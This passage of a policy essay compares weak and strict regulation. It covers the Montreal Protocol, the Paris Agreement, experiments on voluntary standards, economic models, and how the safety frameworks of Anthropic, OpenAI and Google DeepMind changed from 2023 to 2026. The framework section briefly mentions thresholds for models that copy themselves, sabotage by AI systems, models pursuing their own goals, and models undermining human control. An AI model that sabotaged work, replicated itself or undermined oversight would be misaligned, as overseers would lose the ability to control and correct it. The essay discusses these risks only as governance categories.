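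The 1987 text made the planned 50% cut harder to cancel than the limits were to tighten. The cut would go ahead automatically unless two-thirds of the members voting, with at least two-thirds of total consumption, decided otherwise. Countries with slightly more than a third of consumption could therefore keep the cut in place, while only countries with more than half could block a tightening on consumption alone. Members later replaced the consumption test for adjustments with a requirement for separate majorities among richer and poorer countries, which gave each group a veto.

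The treaty also allowed any country to adopt stricter limits. A narrow grandfathering clause let some countries with CFC factories under construction add the planned output to their 1986 baseline if they finished the factories by the end of 1990. A larger baseline made a 50% cut easier to meet, but it no longer helped once the limit reached zero.

### Trade limits and the fund

A country outside the treaty might have profited by making CFCs for everyone else. The Protocol required members to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of its taking effect. From 1993, poorer members could not export them to non-members, and richer members had to count such exports as their own consumption. The treaty also provided for a ban on imported products that contained the chemicals. A non-member could avoid the import bans by showing that it already met the limits.

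These rules made membership more attractive as the treaty grew, because each country that joined reduced the market open to those outside. The process resembles Arthur's model, but here it favoured the stricter option.

Poorer countries had used few CFCs and had less money to replace them. Those that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could meet each limit ten years late. In 1990 members also agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which in 1991 began helping these countries pay to replace CFCs. UNEP dates the end of CFC production and consumption in all member countries to 2010. The delay and the fund were introduced so close together that it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the phase-out.

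### Why producers stopped resisting

CFC makers had good reason to resist limits while they had no substitute to sell. A safer chemical would probably cost more, so a company that switched alone while CFCs remained legal would lose sales to its competitors. A limit on all producers removed that problem and created a market for substitutes, which large companies with research laboratories were in the best position to supply.

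DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, publicly supported international limits in 1986. In March 1988, six months after the Montreal meeting, it announced that it would stop making them. Days earlier, an international panel of scientists had reported that ozone was thinning well beyond Antarctica, so commercial interest may not have been the only reason for DuPont's decision, or even the main one.

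The treaty's schedule also followed the progress of substitutes. NOAA lists their availability among the factors that determined how fast members phased out each group of chemicals. For example, members only froze halons in 1987, and in 1990 they allowed exceptions for essential uses that had no adequate alternative. In 1992 they set an earlier end date for halons than for CFCs.

The Montreal limits meant that the market for CFCs would shrink, which gave manufacturers a reason to invest in alternatives. The 1976 US chemicals law had nearly the opposite effect, because it favoured old chemicals over their substitutes. But substitutes can create new groups with an interest in keeping them. The protocol's members discussed HFCs, a substitute for CFCs, for six years before agreeing in 2015 even to work towards an amendment.

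Some of the tightening might have happened without the 1987 treaty, because the scientific findings were becoming more alarming and substitutes were improving. But governments would have had to negotiate and ratify a new agreement, whereas the Protocol's members already had expert panels, a reporting system and a way to vote.

### Should a treaty start broad or strict?

The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that a small group of committed countries can agree on demanding terms, admit others later, and end up with deeper cooperation than a large group that began with weak rules most countries would accept.

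A voting example shows one way this could happen. Suppose nine countries each want a different cut in a pollutant, from 10% to 90% in steps of 10 points, and any change to their common target needs six votes. If all nine join at once and raise the target gradually from zero, they will stop at 40%, because only five of them want to go further. If the three keenest countries begin at 80% and the others join afterwards, the newcomers can lower the target only to 60%, because only five countries want less than that. The same countries under the same voting rule end up at 40% or 60%, depending on where they started.

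The example relies on reluctant countries joining a strict agreement, but many would prefer to stay out. An agreement with few members also achieves little if production moves to countries outside it. Restricting trade with non-members helps with both problems, but only if the members' combined market is large enough for outsiders to care about losing access to it.

The Montreal Protocol has features of both approaches. It needed only eleven ratifications to take effect, but those countries had to account for two-thirds of world consumption. The first members accepted a substantial cut, and later ones had to accept the limits in force when they joined, although poorer countries were given extra time. Membership grew to 198 parties as the limits became stricter. The Protocol's success therefore gives some support both to Downs and his co-authors and to people who favour a modest start. A treaty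 that began with every country and required almost nothing of them would be a better test of the broad approach.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 comes closer. Nearly every country joined, and each sets its own pledge on greenhouse gas emissions and submits a new one every five years. Its designers hoped that each round would be more ambitious than the last. The latest pledges were due in February 2025, and 95% of countries missed the deadline, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2025). By late March 2026, more than 130 countries had submitted one. IEA's *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions* found that the new pledges together imply no faster annual cuts than the previous round. The United States left the agreement in January 2026.

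If countries keep their current pledges in full, emissions will fall by 11 to 15% between 2025 and 2035. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reported that they would have to fall by 45% to keep the overshoot of the Paris Agreement's 1.5°C goal as small as possible. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects warming of 2.7°C by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if governments meet their 2030 and 2035 targets. The 2.6°C projection is unchanged from a year earlier.

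Like the Montreal Protocol, the Paris Agreement has regular reviews, but its members cannot vote to impose stricter targets on one another, and it does not restrict trade with countries that stay out. These differences may explain part of the difference in results. Climate change is also a much harder problem. A few chemical companies made most CFCs, while more than 70% of greenhouse gas emissions come from fossil fuels, which every economy uses. Many governments would probably have refused to join a climate treaty that let two-thirds of the members decide how much the rest had to cut.

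## Experiments and economic models of weak rules

None of the five histories shows what would have happened without the weak first rule. Experiments come closer to showing this, because a researcher can tell randomly chosen people about a weak measure and compare their support for a strong one with everyone else's. The difference directly measures forestalling, though only in what people say they want. Economists use models to work out what companies and regulators would do if each consistently pursued its own interests.

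### Voluntary programmes and support for regulation

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested whether companies can head off strict environmental rules by voluntarily adopting modest ones. They ran experiments on voters, activists and government officials, and the bird conservation society Audubon helped with the study of activists. In all three groups, news of a fairly modest voluntary programme made people less inclined to seek much stricter regulation.

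The results for activists and officials are more worrying for reformers than the results for voters. Voters seldom start campaigns for new rules, so a determined campaign might still win a law after most voters had lost interest. That would be harder if activists and officials had lost interest too.

The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined the programme. The European carmakers' promise should therefore have lowered demand for a law more than Responsible Care did. Together, the European, Japanese and Korean manufacturers' promises covered most new cars sold in the EU, while most chemical companies stayed outside Responsible Care. A company that refuses to join a voluntary standard may also help keep up the pressure for a compulsory one.

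One of the researchers explained the strategy in a piece published by Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2019). Companies may do more than the law requires to persuade citizens, activists and politicians that burdensome rules are unnecessary. Examples include stock exchanges' circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices move too far and might dissuade a government from imposing a tax. The experiments show that this strategy can work, but they don't measure how many voluntary programmes companies adopt for that reason.

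News of voluntary action often weakens support for legislation, but it can also strengthen it. Another team ran two studies on politically contested practices, such as cage-free eggs and sustainable forestry. The researchers thought a company's announcement might either reassure people that the private sector had the problem under control or alert them to a problem that needed a law. They found that announcements could increase support for legislation, and that the effect depended on people's politics.

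### A carbon tax and an easier alternative

Adopting a weak policy can also keep a government from adopting a stronger one. In 2019 three behavioural scientists published six experiments on "nudges", policies that steer people's choices without restricting them. The main nudge would have enrolled households in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. Participants imagined that they were policymakers and decided whether to adopt a stronger policy, a carbon tax of $40 a ton.

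In some of the experiments, half of the participants could only adopt or reject the tax, while the others could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In the rest, everyone decided on both policies, but some considered the nudge first. Two experiments repeated the test with retirement policy, where the nudge was automatic enrolment in a savings plan and the stronger policy was an expansion of Social Security, the American state pension.

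| Comparison | People | Support for the stronger policy without the nudge, or before it | Support with the nudge, or after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax, first experiment | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| Carbon tax, repeat | 401 | 72% | 63% |
| Carbon tax, costs emphasised | 399 | 46% | 38% |
| Carbon tax, costs emphasised, green nudge | 402 | 45% | 26% |
| Carbon tax, costs emphasised, retirement nudge | 400 | 44% | 44% |
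| Carbon tax, order varied | 409 | 61% | 43% |
| Social Security, order varied | 401 | 59% | 41% |
| Carbon tax, policy graduates | 321 | 76% | 59% |
| Social Security, policy graduates | 320 | 64% | 54% |
| Carbon tax, last experiment | 379 | 70% | 60% |

Several of the smaller drops could be due to chance alone, but the pattern is consistent. Across the environmental experiments, the nudge lowered support for the tax by 0.30 standard deviations, which is about 14 percentage points when opinion is evenly divided. The policy graduates showed the effect despite their training. They were alumni of a public policy school, and just over half had held jobs in which they influenced policy.

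Support for the carbon tax fell only when the easier policy addressed the same problem. The retirement nudge did not reduce support, so participants were not simply reluctant to choose two policies at once. Many of them also overrated the easier policy, and on average judged it at least as effective as the tax.

This misjudgement was easy to correct. Of those who considered the nudge first in the last experiment, 60% supported the tax. When the researchers added that the nudge would have only a small effect on emissions, 72% did. Support for the nudge hardly changed. Telling people that the government could use the tax revenue to cut other taxes worked about equally well.

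The order mattered in only one direction, because considering the tax first did not make people less willing to adopt the nudge. About 86% supported the nudge in the main test of order. Campaigners who ask for a strong rule first therefore seem unlikely to lose much support for a weak one, at least among the public.

Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support for climate policies*, reviewed this kind of research. To avoid the problem, Raimi advised campaigners to promote specific actions with a large effect, describe their effects accurately, choose actions that clearly resemble the policies they want, and present them as steps towards a larger goal. A legislator who backs a weak AI law could follow most of this advice by describing the law as a first step and saying which risks it does not address. A company that hopes to avoid regulation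 has no reason to add such a warning to its voluntary standard, and the egg producers' "Animal Care Certified" seal suggested the opposite.

It is unclear whether the effect would be as large for AI. Voters would pay a carbon tax themselves, whereas AI companies would bear most of the direct cost of a safety rule, so voters may have less reason to prefer an easier substitute. A promise of other tax cuts restored support for the carbon tax, which fits this idea. But in the second experiment, emphasising the cost of the tax lowered support for it without enlarging the effect of the nudge, which was 8 or 9 points either way.

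### Small requests and large ones

Advocates of starting with weak standards can point to a different line of research, on the foot-in-the-door technique, in which an experimenter makes a request small enough that most people agree, then a larger one. In a 1979 study, people who had agreed to help promote a blood drive were more likely to sign up to give blood.

Beaman and colleagues combined the results of many studies of the technique in a 1983 meta-analysis. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) lists it among several meta-analyses that found a reliable effect. But the effect was not large. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, another meta-analysis from the 1980s, found a correlation of 0.17 between the small request and later agreement, even under the best conditions. If about half of all people agree to the large request,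 that is like raising agreement from 41.5% to 58.5%. The length of the delay between the two requests made no difference, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to amend a law years after it passes.

Ferguson and colleagues' own estimate is higher. They combined 37 results from studies that requested socially useful behaviour, such as volunteering or giving to charity, and found an effect of 0.44 standard deviations, enough to raise agreement from 40% to about 60%. This is probably too high, because the studies averaged only 90 participants and none of the unpublished results the researchers collected came from studies of this kind. Researchers are less likely to publish experiments that find no effect, so published results tend to exaggerate effects.

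In the 176 results that did not use the foot-in-the-door method, Ferguson and colleagues found a small effect in the opposite direction. People who had done, recalled or imagined something good behaved worse afterwards than people who had not, by 0.11 standard deviations. Psychologists call this moral licensing, and it may be weaker than early studies suggested. In a well-known experiment, people who had rejected prejudiced statements were then more willing to discriminate in an imaginary hiring decision, by 0.87 standard deviations, but a replication with more than 3,000 people found an effect of only 0.15.

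Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, argued that the results are mixed because a small request sets off several psychological processes at once. Someone who agrees may start to see themselves as helpful and want to act consistently, but may also resent the pressure. The technique can work, fail or backfire depending on which process is strongest.

Much of the apparent conflict between this research and the work on forestalling arises because the participants did different things. In a foot-in-the-door study, the person who receives the large request has already agreed to a small one. The nearest political equivalent is a legislator who voted for a weak law, or a company that signed a weak standard. The voters Malhotra studied had only heard about what companies did. A weak standard could therefore make the people who adopted it more willing to go further and make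 everyone else less interested in doing so. However, findings about requests such as signing up to give blood may not carry over to voting for a law that a wealthy industry opposes.

Psychologists have also studied the reverse technique, door-in-the-face, in which the experimenter makes a large request, expecting a refusal, and then makes a smaller one. *50 year review of the door in the face message strategy* (2025) found that using the technique had a correlation of 0.14 with whether people said yes, across 89 comparisons, but only 0.08 with whether they did what the experimenter had asked, across 53. The earlier meta-analysis found that the technique worked only if the second request came soon after the first. Asking for a strict law and settling for a weak one may make the weak one slightly easier to pass, but only within the same negotiation.

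### From survey answers to laws

Surveys are a poor guide to what legislatures will do. Participants in the carbon tax experiments gave hypothetical answers a few minutes after reading a short description, without hearing from anyone who would campaign for or against the policy. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, follows the economist Mancur Olson in arguing that the interest groups on each side are a better guide to political outcomes than polls. Most voters do not know about most issues or will not change their vote over them, so politicians can ignore their views. Congress, for example, passed no general privacy law despite strong public support for one.

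Survey results matter most where voters decide directly, as Californians did on hens and privacy. A drop in support from 61% to 43%, as in one of the carbon tax experiments, would turn a winning ballot measure into a losing one. In a legislature, the same drop might not affect a bill that already lacked members' support, or it might give a hesitant member an excuse to vote no.

The experiments are still good evidence that forestalling is real, and they suggest that it commonly reduces support for a stronger policy by 8 to 19 points. How long the loss lasts is unclear, since people may forget about a weak measure within weeks, or companies may advertise it for years.

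### When companies regulate themselves

*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models a company, activists who can boycott it, and in some versions a regulator who can impose a rule. Without a regulator, the company regulates itself to prevent or end a boycott. In that case, the possibility of self-regulation helps the activists and hurts the company, because the activists can gain something by boycotting.

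An active regulator reverses these results. The company now regulates itself to avoid a public rule, and the activists start and continue boycotts to make that rule more likely. Self-regulation saves the cost of administering a public rule but causes delay.

This model fits two of the historical cases fairly well. American campaigners won cage-free pledges from companies when no federal regulator was involved, while European carmakers made their promise in order to avoid a law. On this model, campaigners should welcome voluntary standards where no government is likely to act and be more suspicious of them where a government is about to act.

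### Learning about a technology before its makers grow powerful

Lawmakers often say they want to understand AI better before they regulate it. Whether that is sensible depends partly on how they can learn. Callander summarises two models from 2024 that lead to different advice. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's model supports caution where researchers can discover a technology's harms in a laboratory, since society can wait for the results before allowing the industry to expand. Joshua Gans's model considers harms that people discover only by using the technology. In that case, it can be best to let the industry grow despite the risk, and sometimes to speed it up so that people learn about the harms sooner.

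An invented example shows why. Suppose a technology has an 80% chance of being harmless and worth 10 a year to society, and a 20% chance of causing harm worth 100 a year. The expected value of using it for a year is 8 minus 20, or −12. One year of study or use will reveal whether it is harmful, and people could then use it for another ten years.

If laboratory tests can settle the question, society should wait. It gains nothing in the first year, then has an 80% chance of gaining 100 over the next ten years, for an expected gain of 80. If only use can settle the question, society should go ahead. It loses 12 in the first year but has the same chance of later gains, so its expected gain is 68, compared with nothing if it never uses the technology.

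But the second calculation assumes that governments will withdraw a harmful technology. If they cannot, society faces the expected loss of 12 in each of the eleven years, a total of −132, and should never have adopted the technology. Gans considered both reversible and irreversible adoption. Callander adds that reversibility depends on politics. As an industry grows, it gains employees, money and public sympathy, and at some point it can stop the government from acting on what the government has learned.

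Callander calls this a race between policymakers and a new interest group. His argument has no equations, but an example with illustrative numbers shows how it works. Suppose regulators will know which rule they need when the industry's yearly sales reach $100 billion, but companies will be able to block any rule once sales reach $80 billion. The regulators would then know which rule they need too late to adopt it. Halving the industry's growth rate would not help them, because learning and political power both depend on growth, so both would arrive later and in the same order. A law requiring companies to report incidents and test results might help, if it let regulators learn enough by the time sales reached $70 billion.

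The industry will not volunteer all of this information. Callander cites joint work with H. Li on companies that know more than the government about the harms their products may cause. Policymakers struggle to get that knowledge from companies that hope to profit from the technology, and greater competition makes this harder. Voluntary reporting is therefore a weak substitute for compulsory reporting when many companies are competing to release products.

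Callander suggests two ways to win the race. One is to make it harder for companies to turn wealth into political influence. The other is for Congress to give an independent agency authority over AI early, which the industry would then find hard to take away because most bills need more than a simple majority in the Senate. He asks how the finance industry would look if Congress had created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau before the abuses of the 2000s. The industry could come to control the agency, so it matters who staffs it and what powers it has.

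The other is to shape the industry so that no company has every source of political power. A company with a lot of money is less formidable if a different company provides the jobs and the popular products. Callander cites as a warning the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the American elections of 2024.

This argument gives some support to a weak law that creates an agency with room to act later, much like the statutes Karnofsky suggested, but none to a weak law that lets companies grow while nobody gathers evidence or gains authority, which is roughly what happened with online privacy. By the same argument, basing a standard on the leading companies' current practice is risky. Early entrants can lobby for standards that favour their own technology, and later ones may copy that technology for fear that the rules will change to their disadvantage.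 The standard could then lock in a technical approach as well as a level of strictness.

### A weak rule that lowers safety

A weak rule can also make products less safe before there is any political reaction to it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how this could happen when one company develops a general-purpose model and another builds an application on it. The developer chooses how much to invest in the model's safety, and the builder then decides how much to add. The two share the revenue, which in the simplest version depends only on the final product's safety.

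Suppose the product earns 2 for each unit of safety and the companies split this equally. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the model has safety D and the finished product has safety P, their profits are:

developer's profit = P − D²

builder's profit = P − (P − D)²

Without any rule, the builder adds safety until another small increase would cost more than it brings in. That point is 0.5, however much the developer has invested. The developer knows this and faces the same trade-off, so it also invests 0.5. The product ends up with safety of 1.0, and each company earns 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

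Now suppose the government requires the builder to sell products with safety of at least 0.9. The product already exceeds this minimum, but the rule lets the developer invest nothing and leave all the safety work to the builder. Raising safety from 0 to 0.9 costs the builder 0.81 out of its revenue of 0.90, so it still earns 0.09, which is better than leaving the market. The developer earns 0.90 instead of 0.75, so it prefers to invest nothing, and the product's safety falls from 1.0 to 0.9.

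In this example, a floor below 0.75 has no effect, because the developer would earn less by letting safety fall to it. A floor between 0.75 and 1.0 lowers safety to the floor, and one above 1.0 raises it. The harmful rules are therefore slightly weaker than existing practice. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some floor on the builder alone will backfire whenever both companies get a share of the revenue. The harmful range is narrower when the developer's share is smaller. If the developer received a fifth of the revenue instead of half, only floors between 0.9 and 1.0 would reduce safety.

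Rules on both companies solve the problem because the developer can no longer leave its share of the work to the builder. The table shows the outcomes under several combinations of rules.

| Minimum for the model | Minimum for the product | Final safety | Developer's profit | Builder's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| None | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
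| 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last two rows show that stricter rules on both companies can make both richer. Each company pays the full cost of its investment but receives only half of the extra revenue, so without a rule both invest too little. They might promise each other to invest more, but the builder moves last and would profit from breaking its promise. A legal minimum makes the promise credible, so a company in this position would have a selfish reason to ask for regulation.

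Laufer and colleagues also simulated 49,686 versions of a game in which the companies invest in both performance and safety. Weak rules backfired there too, mostly when the required minimum was just below the level of safety reached without regulation and applied mainly to the builder.

The model assumes that safer products earn more and that companies always obey the rule or leave the market. The first assumption is doubtful for the dangers that most worry advocates of strict AI rules, because customers do not pay extra for a model that is less useful to terrorists. If safety earned nothing, neither company would invest in it without a rule, so a weak rule could not reduce their investment.

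The game also ends after one round, so it doesn't model lock-in over time. Its profits do suggest how lock-in might begin. With no rule in place, minimums of 0.6 and 1.2 would raise the developer's profit from 0.75 to 0.84. Under the weak rule on builders, the developer earns 0.90, so it would lose from a switch to those minimums. The builder would gain a great deal from the switch, so the outcome would depend on which of them had more influence over the legislature.

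## AI companies' own safety frameworks, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have revised their safety frameworks often enough since 2023 to show whether voluntary AI standards tighten after companies adopt them. Larger groups of companies also made joint promises to governments in this period, but those promises were less demanding for each company than the frameworks were.

### Promises in Washington and Seoul

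In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight commitments to the White House. They promised to test new models for dangers before release, protect model weights, share information about risks and let outsiders report flaws. They also promised to find ways to mark AI-generated content, publish their models' capabilities and limits, study social risks, and apply AI to problems such as disease. Nine more companies signed over the following year.

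The White House commitments named no danger that would oblige a company to hold back a model, and several of them applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market. The companies said they would keep the commitments until laws covered the same issues. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 signatories on what they had disclosed. The average score was 53% overall and 17% on protecting model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. Companies have reasons to keep security measures secret, so the 17% probably understates what they did.

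Sixteen companies, including Zhipu from China, Mistral from France and Samsung from South Korea, made stricter promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to assess the risks of their models, define thresholds at which a risk would be unacceptable without protections, and publish a framework for doing so by the Paris summit of February 2025 (Pistillo, 2025, *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*). In the extreme case, a company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below its threshold. The joint standard had tightened within ten months, although each company could choose its own thresholds.

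Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 all launched frameworks around the time of the Paris summit, Wildeford reported. Twelve companies had one by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for the research organisation GovAI. Critics whose work Pistillo reviewed complained that the early frameworks were too vague for outsiders to check. OpenAI's, for example, referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, and reasonable people could disagree about whether a model provided it.

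### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy described AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more dangerous. ASL-2 applied to the models of the time and ASL-3 to models that could, among other things, help people make catastrophic weapons. Anthropic left the higher levels mostly undefined. According to the original text, which PC Gamer quoted, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety measures fell behind.

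The table shows the main changes since then. Most come from the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which runs to July 2026, and the rest from Williams and Freund's comparison.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Maximum interval between full rounds of testing rises from three months to six | Looser |
| October 2024 | A model that can survive and copy itself triggers more tests instead of stronger safeguards | Looser |
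| October 2024 | New threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research | Tighter |
| October 2024 | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones, where the first version allowed this only in an "extreme emergency" | Looser |
| March 2025 | New threshold for models that could help states develop weapons | Tighter |
| March 2025 | Anthropic no longer has to define tests for the next safety level in advance | Looser |
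| May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| February 2026 | Implied promise to pause disappears | Looser |
| February 2026 | Protecting model weights from hostile states becomes a recommendation to the industry | Looser |
| February 2026 | Threshold for automating an entry-level researcher disappears | Looser |
| February 2026 | New category for sabotage by AI systems | Tighter |
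| February 2026 | Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, covering some unreleased models | Tighter |
| February 2026 | Outside review becomes compulsory in narrow circumstances | Tighter |
| April 2026 | A trust that helps oversee the company can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Tighter |
| May 2026 | New wording of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | More precise |
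| July 2026 | Anthropic must say publicly when it has redacted a risk report | Tighter |
| July 2026 | Unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of everyone with regular clearance | Looser |

Anthropic mostly tightened its rules on what it must look for and report, and loosened those on what it must do about a dangerous model. A company can publish a report without delaying a product, so the tighter rules cost it less than a pause would.

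Some of the loosening came from experience with the policy. Anthropic (2026) lists several ways it fell short in the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late, and in some tests it left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The next version doubled the interval between tests, because the shorter one had led teams to put frequency ahead of quality.

The policy also made Anthropic do things it might otherwise have put off. In May 2025 the company activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which include classifiers, programs that scan conversations and block help with weapons. It says it developed increasingly accurate classifiers to comply. But that same month it narrowed ASL-3's security requirements so that they no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that people were more likely to misuse a model by getting around its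 restrictions than by stealing it. The argument is plausible, but the policy didn't bind Anthropic tightly, because the company could change a requirement in the month it had to meet it.

### The end of the promise to pause

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still called itself "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The February 2026 rewrite removed that language. It separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and put the more demanding safeguards among the recommendations.

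The main reason was competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. The policy acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

Anthropic (2026) also found that the thresholds were harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the same tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but this was unlikely if it couldn't say for certain that a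 model had crossed one.

Some of the higher requirements were also more than any single company could meet. The research organisation RAND had concluded that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining the higher safety levels so that it could easily comply, but thought this would defeat the levels' purpose. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous, because doing so could have forced a pause.

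In place of the general promise, Anthropic made narrower ones that depend on its competitors:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could do or greatly speed up the work of large research teams, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the model is safe, or until it loses its lead.
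- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong safety case, it will match their protections for its own highly capable models and delay until it can.
- If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay anything.

Suppose two companies are level with Anthropic, one careful and one reckless. Anthropic has no lead, so the first promise does not apply. The reckless company cannot make a strong safety case, so the second does not apply either. One reckless competitor therefore releases Anthropic from any duty to delay. This is also when pausing would put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage. Anthropic later added that it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

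Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. He reports that some now consider all such commitments worthless, and asks why any other company would make a promise that Anthropic could not keep. Semafor reported that an Anthropic board member defended the change as a move away from "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

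Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. They had never thought a pause likely, and the clause about rivals had always made the promise conditional. They would rather a company state its limits openly than keep a commitment it will not follow. But a company that broke a clear promise would at least have attracted scrutiny and perhaps regulation, and they doubt that a company admitting to high risk in a report would get the same reaction. They also point out that Anthropic's argument about competition implies it should campaign harder for regulation that binds everyone.

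Karnofsky's plan for starting early relied on embarrassment to hold companies to their promises, but Anthropic retreated despite the embarrassment. The reaction may still have made the next retreat harder, for Anthropic or for a competitor.

### A threshold that kept moving

Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research several times as its models approached it. Under the 2025 version, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, the company would have had to publish a case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached this threshold, but said it was getting harder to be confident of this. Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote its framework and removed the threshold. It did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised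 a few months earlier.

The rewrite kept a higher threshold, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 rate into one year. In April, Anthropic specified that this meant doubling the overall rate of AI progress, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. In July it added that a model would not cross the threshold if progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been much slower without AI tools.

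For example, suppose AI progress would have fallen to half its former speed without AI tools, but the tools restore it to full speed. The tools have doubled the rate of progress, yet the model has not crossed the threshold. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should detect runaway acceleration, and that a steady trend might just continue. This makes the definition more precise, but it also lets AI do a large share of the research before the company has to respond.

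METR later concluded that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might have crossed an early warning threshold by then (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and a major revision in April 2025. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. The table compares the first versions with those revisions.

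| Company and clause | First version | By the end of 2025 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, thresholds | Four levels of risk in four areas, including persuasion | Two levels in three areas, without persuasion | More precise, but narrower |
| OpenAI, safeguards | No release if the risk remains above "medium" after safeguards, and no further development if it remains "critical" | Safeguards before release at "high", and a halt to development at "critical" until OpenAI has defined adequate ones | Little change |
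| OpenAI, outside review | Independent auditors check the results of tests | Outsiders test a model if OpenAI thinks it necessary and feasible | Looser |
| OpenAI, rivals | No clause | OpenAI may reduce safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but must say so and stay more protective than the rival | Looser |
| Google DeepMind, thresholds | Mostly about misuse, autonomy and AI research | Adds manipulation and models that might undermine human control | Tighter |
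| Google DeepMind, safeguards | A menu of security levels, not assigned to particular dangers | A recommended security level for each danger, and a safety case before release and some internal uses | Tighter |
| Google DeepMind, outside review | Still deciding when to alert outside bodies | Aims to inform governments if a model poses a serious, unmitigated risk to the public | Slightly tighter |
| Google DeepMind, rivals | No clause | Its adoption of the safeguards may depend on whether others adopt similar ones | Looser |

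The three companies' frameworks became more alike because Anthropic started with the most ambitious one and loosened it the most, while Google DeepMind's was the vaguest at first and had the most room to be tightened.

All three companies also made their promises more dependent on what rivals do. Google DeepMind described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry a year before Anthropic did. Wildeford had warned of this problem in 2025, comparing the companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each is better off cutting corners whatever the others do, but all would be better off if none did. A company cannot solve that problem by revising its framework, because it controls only its own conduct.

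### What outside reviewers found

Companies still write, apply and enforce their own frameworks. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) compares this to Boeing employees doing much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and again in 2019. The paper argues that a company can complete every safety procedure in good faith and still drift towards disaster, because each release that goes well makes the next one easier to approve.

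Outside review has expanded quickly, mostly before written rules called for it. METR reviewed a pilot report on sabotage by Anthropic's models in October 2025 (METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025)), four months before Anthropic's policy mentioned compulsory reviews. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside the companies (METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026)).

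The February 2026 rule was narrower. It required a review only if a report covered a highly capable model and Anthropic had redacted so much that outsiders could not judge the report's conclusions. Anthropic decides whether both conditions hold, though since April the trust has been able to ask for a review at any time.

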